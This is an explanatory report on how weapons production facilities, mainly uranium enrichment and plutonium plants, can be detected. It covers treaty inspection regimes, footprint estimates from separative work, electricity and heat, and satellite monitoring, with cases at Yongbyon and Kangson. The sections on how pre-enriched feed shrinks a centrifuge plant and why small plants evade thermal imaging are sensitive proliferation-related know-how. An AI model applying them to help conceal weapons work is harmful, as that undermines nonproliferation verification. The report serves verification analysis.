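# Observable signatures of weapons production facilities and their role in verification

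## What weapons production leaves behind and who looks for it

In arms control, a signature is a physical or documentary trace of a production activity that an outsider can observe. Examples include warm water downstream of a reactor, a customs record for imported machine parts, and a speck of enriched uranium on a factory wall. Most states have promised by treaty not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a state that breaks its promise will usually try to hide it. Anyone checking for violations has to find such traces and then work out which of several possible activities left them.

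Nuclear plants get most of the attention, partly because they are rare and specialised. Civilian chemical plants are hundreds of times more numerous, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and much of their equipment could be used to make either pesticides or nerve agents.

### Three kinds of trace

Some traces of weapons production are physically unavoidable. A reactor that makes plutonium for a modest weapons programme gives off as much heat as a small city, and that heat has to go into air or water. An enrichment plant needs electricity and a large mass of uranium to start from. Even unavoidable traces can be small, though, and a small modern enrichment plant may draw no more power than a big commercial building.

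Other traces are organisational and come from putting up buildings, hiring people and buying equipment. Even a state with long nuclear experience would need at least several hundred people for a secret weapons programme, according to the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). Organisational traces depend on the choices of those in charge. A government can decide to do without conspicuous fences and guard posts, so an analyst can infer very little from their absence.

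The rest come from imperfect operation. Pipes leak, filters let particles through, and waste must be disposed of. How much escapes depends on the plant's design, the skill of its operators and how rushed they are. The National Research Council warned that neither the monitor nor the cheating state can reliably predict the amount.

Heat is hard to hide, but it has many innocent sources. A particle of weapons-grade uranium has very few, but a well-run plant may release almost no such particles. The radioactive gas krypton-85 comes closest to being both hard to hide and unlikely to have an innocent source. It escapes when a plant dissolves used reactor fuel, and operators find it very difficult to contain because it is a noble gas, which reacts with almost nothing.

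### From ore to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Both are made from natural uranium, in which only about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. In HEU, at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, and weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%.

A mill first extracts uranium from the ore as a powder called yellowcake. A chemical plant converts the powder into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then separates the isotopes. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most plants exploit the slight difference in their weight. Each pass separates them only a little, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. It produces a small stream rich in uranium-235 and a very large stream of depleted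 uranium, which has lost much of its uranium-235.

In an example from the National Research Council, a plant might turn 1,000 kg of natural uranium into 4 kg of HEU at 90% and 996 kg of depleted uranium at 0.35%. The natural uranium contained 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and only about half of that, 3.6 kg, ended up in the HEU. For each kilogram of HEU, a producer must therefore mine or import about 250 kg of natural uranium and store nearly as much depleted uranium.

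An enrichment plant's visibility depends heavily on the process it uses. The older method, gaseous diffusion, forces gas through porous barriers and needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. A gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that throws the heavier atoms outwards, needs far less space and electricity to do the same work. The National Research Council considered diffusion plants easy to detect and small centrifuge plants much easier to conceal or disguise.

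Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make it. Inside a running reactor, some uranium-238 atoms in the fuel absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239 over several days. Operators then remove the fuel, now intensely radioactive, and let it cool. A second plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Reprocessing requires heavy shielding, and dissolving the fuel releases trapped gases, including krypton-85.

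A plutonium programme thus has a hot reactor at one end and a gas-emitting chemical plant at the other. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in MIT News' *Explained* that these features make plutonium the easier of the two routes to detect. The National Research Council judged it practically impossible to hide plutonium production, but that judgement depends on how hard it is to hide the reactor. A reprocessing plant is harder to detect, but it is useless without used fuel, and a state without a secret reactor would have to take that fuel from a civilian one, where inspectors track it.

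Once a state has its material, most of these traces stop. Turning a few kilograms of metal into a weapon requires expertise and precise work, but it uses little feed material and gives off little heat. The United States assembles its warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, in distinctive cells that can contain an accidental explosion. The National Research Council judged that a government willing to expose its workers to more danger could use almost any large building. Kemp told MIT News that the job could be done "even in a big kitchen". Radiation does not reveal the site either, because detectors pick up bomb material only from about 100 metres or less, and shielding shortens that range. A test explosion would be conspicuous, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a state can field a workable weapon without one.

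Verification therefore concentrates on the material. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that production of the material offers the best chance of detecting a secret programme, but noted that outsiders had missed a large part of Iraq's. A state that already has a hidden stock of plutonium or HEU, left over from an earlier programme or obtained from abroad, does not need a production plant. The National Research Council accepted that new weapons made from such a stock would be much more likely to escape detection.

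### Checking the list and looking beyond it

A verifier has two jobs. The first is to check the plants that a state has declared, which inspectors call verifying correctness. They know the address, have the design drawings and can compare the operator's books with what is physically there. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, likens this to auditing a bank. The second job, which inspectors call verifying completeness, is to find any undeclared facility, meaning a plant that the state should have reported under a treaty or safeguards agreement but did not.

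Of the two, completeness is much harder to verify. The National Research Council found that existing methods could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence. Beyond those sites, the main difficulty was knowing where to look. Once inspectors are inside a suspect building, dust samples would very probably expose any significant enrichment or reprocessing there. A search from a distance therefore only has to identify a site suspicious enough to justify a visit.

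Nuclear verifiers also have a legal advantage over chemical ones. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) may not run an uninspected plant that handles nuclear material, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted one exception, for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. Verifiers who find a chemical plant still have to establish what it is for.

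### Who may look, and where

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, runs the nuclear inspections. It uses inspections, measurements and records, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

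The IAEA's powers in a country depend on the agreements that country has signed. The NPT, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model text, commits the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all the peaceful activities it controls, wherever they are. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, accept inspection only of specified items. In those eight countries the IAEA has no mandate to rule out further weapons plants.

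For two decades, inspectors spent nearly all their effort on declared sites. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, part of it hidden within its declared nuclear programme. A second case, North Korea, followed soon after. According to the IAEA, safeguards had worked well for declared material, but the agency was poorly equipped to detect anything else. A comprehensive agreement allows the agency to request a special inspection elsewhere in the country, but North Korea refused the agency's request for one in 1993.

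Some remedies needed no new law, because the IAEA could already buy satellite images and take environmental samples (dust, air, soil or water that laboratories test for traces of nuclear activity) at the sites it visited. For the rest, its board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to places not declared as nuclear sites. A state that adopts it must report on its whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, on related research even where no nuclear material is involved, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and may take samples beyond the declared locations.

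The notice periods are short. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives them as at least 24 hours for a location outside the declared sites and two hours for certain inspections at declared plants. Access is still limited. The IAEA has to give reasons for a visit, and at a place the state has never listed, its main right is to collect samples.

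The IAEA's annual findings on a state depend partly on its level of access. If a state has only the comprehensive agreement and inspectors see nothing wrong, the IAEA concludes that "declared" nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the Additional Protocol is also in force and the evaluation is complete, it can extend that conclusion to "all" of the state's nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had the Additional Protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's board in June 2026, reported that the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for only 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

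Saudi Arabia is a current example of the gap. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reported that Saudi Arabia had recently accepted a comprehensive agreement but had not signed the Additional Protocol. A planned nuclear deal with the United States would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, though only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi is content with those terms. They may well be good for inspecting declared plants, but quick access to those plants would not help inspectors find undeclared ones.

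Inspectors cannot force a state to honor any of these rights. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since then, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA's board ordered Iran to declare what remained of the stock and admit inspectors, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). By mid-November Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites. The National Research Council had expected the world to treat refusal of a well-founded inspection as an admission of guilt, but Iran's refusal is harder to interpret because it cites the threat of further attack.

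The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the corresponding work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors routinely visit declared plants that make or use chemicals of concern. A member state that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, declared or not. The voting rule favours the accuser, because the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. An on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would need 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour. The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection on its own initiative; a member state has to request it.

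The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

That leaves governments to look for themselves. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which it uses to check on other states from outside their territory. International law accepts such observation from beyond a country's borders or from space, so a state can use it without the other country's consent, even if that country has signed no agreement. It doesn't give the observing state a right to enter facilities. A government can pass what it learns to the IAEA. The IAEA describes information from third parties as a very small part of what it holds, but even a small amount can be valuable. Kemp told MIT News that the most powerful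 insights into Iran's programme had come from traditional intelligence rather than from inspections.

Governments hesitate to share such leads because doing so can reveal how they got them. The National Research Council thought that states could often use commercial satellite images in place of secret ones when they had to justify an inspection. The IAEA now buys commercial images itself, including more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua.

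## Estimating the footprint of a suspected nuclear plant

A verifier looking for a hidden plant first has to work out what observable signs it would produce. The verifier starts by guessing how much bomb material the plant makes in a year, then uses simple arithmetic to estimate the uranium it takes in, the electricity it draws, the floor space it fills and the heat it gives off.

The IAEA measures bomb material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is its planning figure for the amount with which a state might make one bomb, either 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. The National Research Council used the example of a plant that makes ten significant quantities a year. It simplified the uranium figure to 25 kg of HEU, so the plant makes either 250 kg of HEU or 80 kg of plutonium a year.

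### Feed uranium and separative work

All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave again, either in the product or in the depleted uranium, which engineers call tails. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, derives the amount of feed from this balance:

feed ÷ product = (xp − xt) ÷ (xf − xt)

Here xp, xf and xt are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the tails. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. If the product is 90% uranium-235 and the operator leaves 0.3% in the tails, the ratio is 0.897 ÷ 0.00411, or about 218. To make 250 kg of HEU a year, the plant needs about 55 tonnes of natural uranium. A standard shipping cylinder holds 8.4 tonnes of uranium as hexafluoride, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, so a year's supply would fit in seven cylinders.

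The weight of the feed does not show how much sorting the plant has to do. For that, engineers use the separative work unit (SWU). Despite the name, it is not a unit of energy, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, point out. It depends only on the masses of product, tails and feed and on their concentrations, so a given job takes the same number of SWU in any kind of plant. The calculation uses a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

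V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

separative work = P × V(xp) + W × V(xt) − F × V(xf)

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The formula therefore measures how much further the plant separates the isotopes. With 0.3% tails, producing one kilogram of 90% HEU takes about 193 SWU. The National Research Council rounded this to 200, which gives 50,000 SWU a year for the 250 kg.

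An operator can use less uranium by doing more separative work, or the reverse. Leaving 0.2% uranium-235 in the tails cuts the feed to 44 tonnes but raises the work to about 57,000 SWU, while leaving 0.4% takes 72 tonnes of feed and about 43,000 SWU. A verifier who knows roughly how much uranium a state can obtain can therefore narrow down the size of the plant.

The example plant's capacity of 50,000 SWU a year is tiny by commercial standards. According to the World Nuclear Association, one large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year for its fuel. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, by Goldston, Walker and Glaser, uses 4 million SWU a year as the capacity of a typical large plant, which is 80 times as much.

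### Electricity, floor area and heat

The electricity needed for this work depends on the type of plant. For centrifuges, the National Research Council assumed 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU. At 50,000 SWU a year, the plant would use 2.5 million kWh, which is a steady load of about 285 kW over the year's 8,760 hours. The Council also assumed that each centrifuge does 5 SWU of work a year, so the plant would need about 10,000 of them, on a floor of roughly 10,000 square metres. Practically all the electricity ends up as heat, so the plant would give off heat at about the same rate as it uses electricity.

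*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) reports that gaseous diffusion needs about 2,400 kWh per SWU. At that rate, the same 50,000 SWU takes 120 million kWh a year, a steady load of about 14 MW, which is nearly 50 times the centrifuge figure.

The difference arises because each diffusion stage enriches uranium only slightly. Wood and colleagues report that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is at most 0.4% higher in the enriched stream leaving a diffusion stage than in the depleted stream, compared with 20% to 50% higher for a centrifuge. Even early centrifuges can therefore reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages, whereas the American diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages and needed large compressors to push the gas through them.

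A diffusion plant's many stages also set a practical minimum on the size of its building. Wood and colleagues put the power use of diffusion plants at 10,000 watts per square metre. At that rate, a 14 MW plant would need only 1,400 square metres, but real diffusion plants were far larger. Bernstein named Lanzhou in China as the smallest, and it measured about 700 by 100 metres. Each of Portsmouth's three main buildings covered 11 to 13 hectares. Several hectares is a more realistic guess for a diffusion plant of any size.

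The main load in plutonium production is the reactor's own heat. The National Research Council calculated that a reactor making 80 kg of plutonium a year would run at about 250 MW, or slightly more than one megawatt-day of heat per gram. Better engineering can do little to reduce the heat per gram, because the neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium come from splitting other atoms, and each split releases roughly the same amount of heat and leaves only about one neutron to spare.

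| Ten significant quantities a year | Centrifuge plant | Gaseous diffusion plant | Plutonium reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 250 kg of HEU | 250 kg of HEU | 80 kg of plutonium |
| Natural uranium | 44–72 tonnes | 44–72 tonnes | about 80 tonnes |
| Separative work | 50,000 SWU | 50,000 SWU | none |
| Heat released | about 300 kW | about 14 MW | about 250 MW |
| Building | about 10,000 m² | several hectares in practice | large, with special features |

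### Which of these would stand out

An average American home uses about 1.2 kW of electricity, so the centrifuge plant draws as much as 250 homes, as do many large shops, offices and factories. Its load is also thinly spread, at about 30 watts per square metre based on the National Research Council's figures. Wood and colleagues give 160 watts per square metre for a typical centrifuge plant, about the same as a building where people cook and serve food. They consider that too little for infrared imaging to pick out.

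The diffusion plant draws as much power as nearly 12,000 homes. Loads that large or far larger were rare in the 1940s. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage by Kemp reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

Data centres have since made large electrical loads much more common. A single rack of the newest servers can draw more than 100 kW, so three racks would use as much power as the whole centrifuge plant. A large data centre draws 100 MW or more, several times as much as the diffusion plant, and developers are now building sites that will draw a gigawatt. In a country with many data centres, a 14 MW grid connection is no longer remarkable in itself, but it still is if the building has no known business.

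A reactor built only to make plutonium gives off 250 MW of heat with neither a large power supply nor a steady stream of fuel deliveries, and this mismatch makes it stand out more than the heat alone would. Some data centres give off more heat, but they take in as much electricity as they give off in heat, so they have power lines and substations to match. A coal or gas power station has fuel coming in and electricity going out.

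### How the assumptions change the answer

The footprint of a centrifuge plant or reactor shrinks roughly in proportion to its output. A centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity a year needs about 5,000 SWU, 30 kW of power and 1,000 square metres. A reactor that makes one significant quantity a year still releases about 25 MW of heat, more than 800 times as much as the centrifuge plant.

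A bomb may also require less plutonium than a significant quantity. In its discussion of hidden stockpiles, the National Research Council used 4 kg of plutonium per weapon, half the IAEA's figure. A verifier worried about ten plutonium weapons a year should therefore look for a reactor of about 125 MW.

The efficiency of the centrifuges matters more than the tidy figure of 300 kW suggests, because published estimates of their electricity use differ sevenfold:

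| Source | Electricity per SWU | Load at 50,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association, modern centrifuges | 40–50 kWh | 230–290 kW |
| National Research Council | 50 kWh | 290 kW |
| Holdren, modern commercial centrifuges | 100–150 kWh | 570–860 kW |
| Bernstein, a tenth of diffusion | about 240 kWh | 1.4 MW |

The highest estimate comes from *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007), which is based on the P-2, an older Pakistani design. Each P-2 produces 5 SWU a year and draws 200 watts, or about 350 kWh per SWU. Habib's plant uses about 1,000 machines to make one significant quantity a year, draws 200 kW and occupies 500 square metres. A plant ten times larger would draw 2 MW and occupy 5,000 square metres.

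The National Research Council seems to have combined two generations of technology. It assumes centrifuges that do as little separative work as the P-2, but its electricity figure matches the one the World Nuclear Association gives for modern commercial plants. A state building its first secret plant is more likely to have the older technology, so it would be safer to treat 300 kW as the low end of a range up to about 2 MW. Even 2 MW is only a seventh of what the diffusion plant would draw.

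More productive centrifuges also need less room. The commercial centrifuges that Holdren describes each do 50 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them could replace the 10,000 in the example. Iran's IR-2m could do the same work as its older IR-1 in about a fifth of the space, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

A verifier can reverse the calculation to test a suspicion about a particular building. If its power line can deliver at most 100 kW, a plant inside using 50 kWh per SWU could do about 17,500 SWU of work a year, enough to make three and a half significant quantities from natural uranium. A plant using 350 kWh per SWU could make only half of one. The sevenfold uncertainty in energy use carries over to the estimate, but the upper figure still sets a limit on the plant's capacity.

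### Starting with enriched uranium

All these figures assume that the plant starts with natural uranium. If a state already has enriched uranium, the plant can be far smaller, because most of the separation work takes place at low concentrations. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, illustrates this with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. A plant has to remove 860 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 5% enrichment, another 105 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach about 90%. NTI estimates that these three steps take roughly 70%, 20% and 10% of the total effort.

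Holdren calculated the separative work for one kilogram of 93% HEU from different starting materials. From natural uranium it takes 202 SWU. From uranium at 5%, the usual level for reactor fuel, it takes 58 SWU, and from uranium at 60% only 5.3 SWU. Applying his figures to 250 kg of HEU a year, with the range of electricity use above and the National Research Council's ratio of floor area to capacity, gives these footprints:

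| Starting material | Feed needed | Separative work | Electricity | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 58 tonnes | 50,500 SWU | 290 kW–2 MW | 10,000 m² |
| Enriched to 5% | 4.9 tonnes | 14,500 SWU | 80–580 kW | 2,900 m² |
| Enriched to 60% | 390 kg | 1,300 SWU | 8–53 kW | 270 m² |

Other estimates of the effect of reactor-grade feed are similar. Habib found that feed enriched to 4.4% would cut the number of P-2 centrifuges needed to produce one significant quantity a year from about 1,000 to 300. Wood and colleagues estimated that a state could make bomb material about three times faster with such feed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) said more cautiously that such feed could easily more than double a plant's output.

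The lower rows of the table show less work because the rest has already been done elsewhere. A state may have done much of it in a declared plant, to make reactor fuel. The hidden plant is then much harder to see, but it depends on a stock of material that inspectors should be monitoring, and they may find it easier to detect material missing from that stock than to find the plant.

The size of a state's enriched stock is therefore one of the most important numbers in the estimate. According to Murphy (2026), *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. This is slightly more than the amount required in the bottom row of the table.

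Wood and colleagues proposed that states store enriched uranium away from the enrichment plant, in a chemical form such as oxide that cannot go straight back into centrifuges. They accepted that this would do little to reduce the risk from large plants, which could quickly make bomb material even from natural uranium.

### The size of a signal and the chance of noticing it

The separative work formula helps estimate a plant's footprint, meaning the size of its signal, but not whether anyone will notice it. That depends on the surroundings, and on who is looking, how often and with what instruments. A new 14 MW load would attract attention in an empty valley, but probably not beside an aluminium smelter.

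Small centrifuge plants are hard to identify mainly because any industrial country has a great many buildings that draw between 300 kW and 2 MW, and almost none of them enrich uranium. If a verifier flagged every building that fitted the estimate, nearly all the alarms would be false. The estimate becomes useful when other evidence has already narrowed the list of candidate sites. This is partly why Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, considers secret centrifuge programmes enormously difficult to detect.

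Analysts can miss a plant even at a site they already watch. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker an enrichment plant with 2,000 centrifuges, as Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) reported. The plant was at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, in a building once used to make reactor fuel. If the centrifuges were comparable to those in the examples above, the plant would have drawn between 60 and 400 kW, in a complex where foreign analysts already expected nuclear work.

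## Searching satellite images for construction and heat

Satellite images let a verifier search a country that admits no inspectors. The IAEA has had none in North Korea since 2009, so it monitors the country's nuclear plants using satellite images and whatever the government publishes. Analysts outside government also study these plants with commercial images, and their successes and mistakes give a fair idea of what the method can do.

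### From a candidate site to a judgement

An analyst first has to decide where to look, and usually starts from a tip, a place name or a purchase record. Assumptions about where a weapons plant ought to be also guide the search, and sometimes mislead it. Yongbyon and other known North Korean nuclear sites are generally far from the capital. In *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility*, Dill, Laboon and colleagues recall their surprise when a suspected enrichment plant was found close to Pyongyang, which made them reassess their assumptions about the country's nuclear sites.

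The analyst then compares images of the candidate site from different dates. The most valuable ones show the building half-finished, because open foundations and bare frames reveal basements, floors and the layout of the halls. Once the roof is on, the surroundings matter more. Power lines, standby generators, cooling units and ventilation roughly indicate what the process inside requires, while fences and guard posts show only that someone considers the site worth protecting.

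Next, the analyst looks for signs of heat, such as a roof free of snow, a plume of steam or warm water entering a river. Finally, the analyst looks for a different kind of evidence, because more pictures of the same roof reveal little more about the machines under it.

### Optical, thermal and radar images

Most of this work uses optical images, which are ordinary photographs taken from orbit. Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat a surface radiates, and analysts can use this to calculate its temperature. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts can sometimes detect ground that has sunk by a centimetre or so, for instance above a new tunnel, by comparing radar echoes from two passes.

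| Type of image | Useful for | Size of one pixel on the ground | Usual interval between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Construction, vehicles, steam, snow cover | About 30 cm at best; about 3 m for satellites that photograph nearly all land | Daily at 3 m; daily or better at 30 cm if a customer orders it; needs daylight and clear sky |
| Thermal infrared | Temperature of roofs and water | 100 m on the American Landsat 8 and 9 | Eight days with both satellites; needs clear sky |
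| Radar | Building shapes, metal objects, ground movement | Under 50 cm from commercial satellites; about 5 by 20 m from Europe's free Sentinel-1 | 6 to 12 days for Sentinel-1; commercial satellites can return within a day |

Thermal images are by far the coarsest. One Landsat thermal pixel covers a hectare, more than a football pitch, and shows only the average temperature of that area. In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a satellite with a sharper thermal sensor, whose pixels were about 3.5 metres across, but the satellite failed within months.

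### A thermal test on a diffusion plant

Bernstein tested thermal imaging on the Portsmouth diffusion plant, where he could check the images against plant records. Portsmouth made HEU until November 1992 and then switched to reactor fuel. By 1994 its operators had shut down 85% to 90% of the stages in Building 326, which had done the final enrichment.

An online archive held about 200 Landsat-5 images of the site from 1988 to 1998. Cloud, corrupted data and missing previews ruled out all but 50. Bernstein chose one from February 1991 and one from March 1994, outlined the three main buildings and converted the infrared radiation from each roof into a temperature. He then subtracted the average temperature of the whole scene, which gave these differences:

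| Building | February 1991 | March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | +11.8 °C | +21.7 °C |
| 330 | +11.6 °C | +19.7 °C |
| 326, mostly shut down by 1994 | +11.1 °C | +17.7 °C |

All three buildings stood out clearly on both days. Bernstein concluded that in clear weather, through most of the year, thermal images could very likely show that a large diffusion plant was running.

The images were a much less reliable guide to how much of the plant was running. Building 326 looked hotter in 1994, when nearly all its stages were off, than in 1991, when they were on. Much of the difference came from a breeze that was cooling the roofs when the 1991 image was taken. Bernstein estimated that a wind of 15 miles an hour could lower the measured temperature by about 15 °C, and that sunshine could raise it by 10 to 15 °C. He had no image of the plant fully shut down, but he expected even an idle building to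 look warm in the sun.

Comparing the buildings with one another removes some of the weather's effect. The temperature difference between Buildings 333 and 326 grew from less than 1 °C in 1991 to 4 °C in 1994, as expected from the shutdown. But blurring at the edges of the buildings could account for about 2 °C of this, and a small change in a roof's surface for another 2 or 3 °C, so Bernstein did not claim to have detected the shutdown. He recommended using thermal images to trigger inspections or to make them less frequent.

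### Why the result does not carry over to centrifuges

One obstacle is that a building may be too small to identify in thermal images. Bernstein's rule of thumb was that a building should cover about ten pixels for an analyst to recognise it as an operating plant. The newest suspected centrifuge building in North Korea covers about 5,800 square metres, a little over half of one Landsat 9 thermal pixel. A satellite would need thermal pixels about 24 metres across for the building to cover ten of them. SatVu's short-lived satellite had much smaller pixels than that.

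Temperature is a harder problem. Bernstein modelled the roof as a slab that takes in heat from the room below and loses it to the air above:

K × (Tin − Troof) ÷ d = C × (Troof − Tair) + εσ × (Troof⁴ − Tair⁴)

The left side is the heat flowing up through a roof of thickness d and conductivity K. On the right, the first term is the heat that still air carries away, at a rate set by C. The second is the heat that the roof radiates, where ε is the roof's emissivity, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. Diffusion equipment heats the space under the ceiling to at least 60 °C. When the outside air is at 4 °C, the equation gives a roof temperature of about 18 °C, which is 14 °C warmer than the air.

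Centrifuges give off much less heat, and operators use air conditioning to keep the temperature around the machines steady. If the hall is at 25 °C, the roof would be only about 5 °C warmer than the outside air, by the same equation. A sharp thermal camera could measure that difference, but any workshop heated to 25 °C under a similar roof would look the same.

This casts doubt on a claim in Daily NK's *North Korea expands nuclear capabilities*, which presented Landsat 9 thermal images as evidence that Yongbyon's enrichment plant was running and giving off high heat. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) puts the combined floor area of the three centrifuge halls then at the plant at about 3,500 square metres. That is about a third of one pixel, so the satellite would have averaged the halls' heat with that of their surroundings.

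Few diffusion plants, the type Bernstein studied, are left. France closed its plant in 2012, and the United States closed its last one in 2013.

### Steam and warm water at Yongbyon

A reactor gives off so much heat that analysts can often see the effects in ordinary optical images. Yongbyon's small reactor, which makes plutonium for North Korea's weapons, generates about 5 MW of electricity and 20 to 25 MW of heat. The Institute for Science and International Security's *September 11, 2005 satellite photos showing the 5MWe reactor at Yongbyon* (2005) cites a plume from the cooling tower as a sign that the reactor was running again.

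That sign disappeared in 2008, when North Korea destroyed the tower as part of a disarmament deal, according to the US-Korea Institute's *Things Are Heating Up at Yongbyon* (2013). In April 2013 the government announced that it would restart the reactor. Analysts at 38 North, a website about North Korea, followed the repairs and predicted in June that the reactor would be ready by the end of August. An image from 31 August showed white steam rising from the building that houses the turbines and generators, according to 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013).

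The colour and volume of the steam were consistent with a generating system coming into use, but the analysts wrote only that North Korea's 5 MWe reactor was "in or nearing operation", according to the Arms Control Association. Less than three weeks later, 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) described stronger evidence, hot water pouring into the Kuryong River from a new drainpipe that was part of a cooling system completed that summer.

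The IAEA now uses such signs to track the reactor's operation. The agency's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) lists eleven shutdowns of a few days each over a year and one of up to 26 days. The reactor stopped again from mid-August to mid-October 2024, which the agency's experts thought was long enough to refuel it. North Korea has also built a larger light water reactor at Yongbyon. In December 2023 the IAEA saw river ice melting where that reactor's cooling water came out, and concluded that a chain reaction had started inside.

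Reprocessing is harder to recognise, but the duration of activity helps identify it. A separate steam plant serves Yongbyon's reprocessing building, the Radiochemical Laboratory. When the plant ran on and off in the summer of 2023, the IAEA thought waste treatment or maintenance could explain it. From late January 2025, a few months after the reactor stopped for refuelling, the plant ran almost continuously. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, listed this operation among the signs of reprocessing.

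All these observations concern a site that analysts already knew, and mostly plants whose purpose North Korea had declared. Analysts only had to work out whether a plant was running, whereas at Kangson they had to identify the plant's purpose.

### The dispute over Kangson

In 2018 The Washington Post reported that North Korea had a secret enrichment plant, which US intelligence called Kangson. Kangson was an old name for Chollima, a town near Pyongyang, and US agencies often name North Korean military sites after nearby towns. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes how Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute used the name to find the site. They searched the area and ruled out other large facilities. They also checked propaganda footage of leaders visiting local factories, and found one large site that never appeared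 in it.

Images showed a main hall of about 110 by 50 metres inside a kilometre-long wall. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the surrounding roofs but not the hall's. Google Earth had images of the site from 2001, when it was farmland, and from 2009, when the plant was nearly finished, but none in between. The team obtained an image from April 2002 that showed the hall under construction, apparently without an underground level.

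Lewis said the building was suitable for enrichment and had "no obvious inconsistencies", but that his team could not say whether it was an enrichment plant. A US government source gave a firmer identification, confirming to The Diplomat that this was the site US intelligence called Kangson. American agencies had noticed construction there in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

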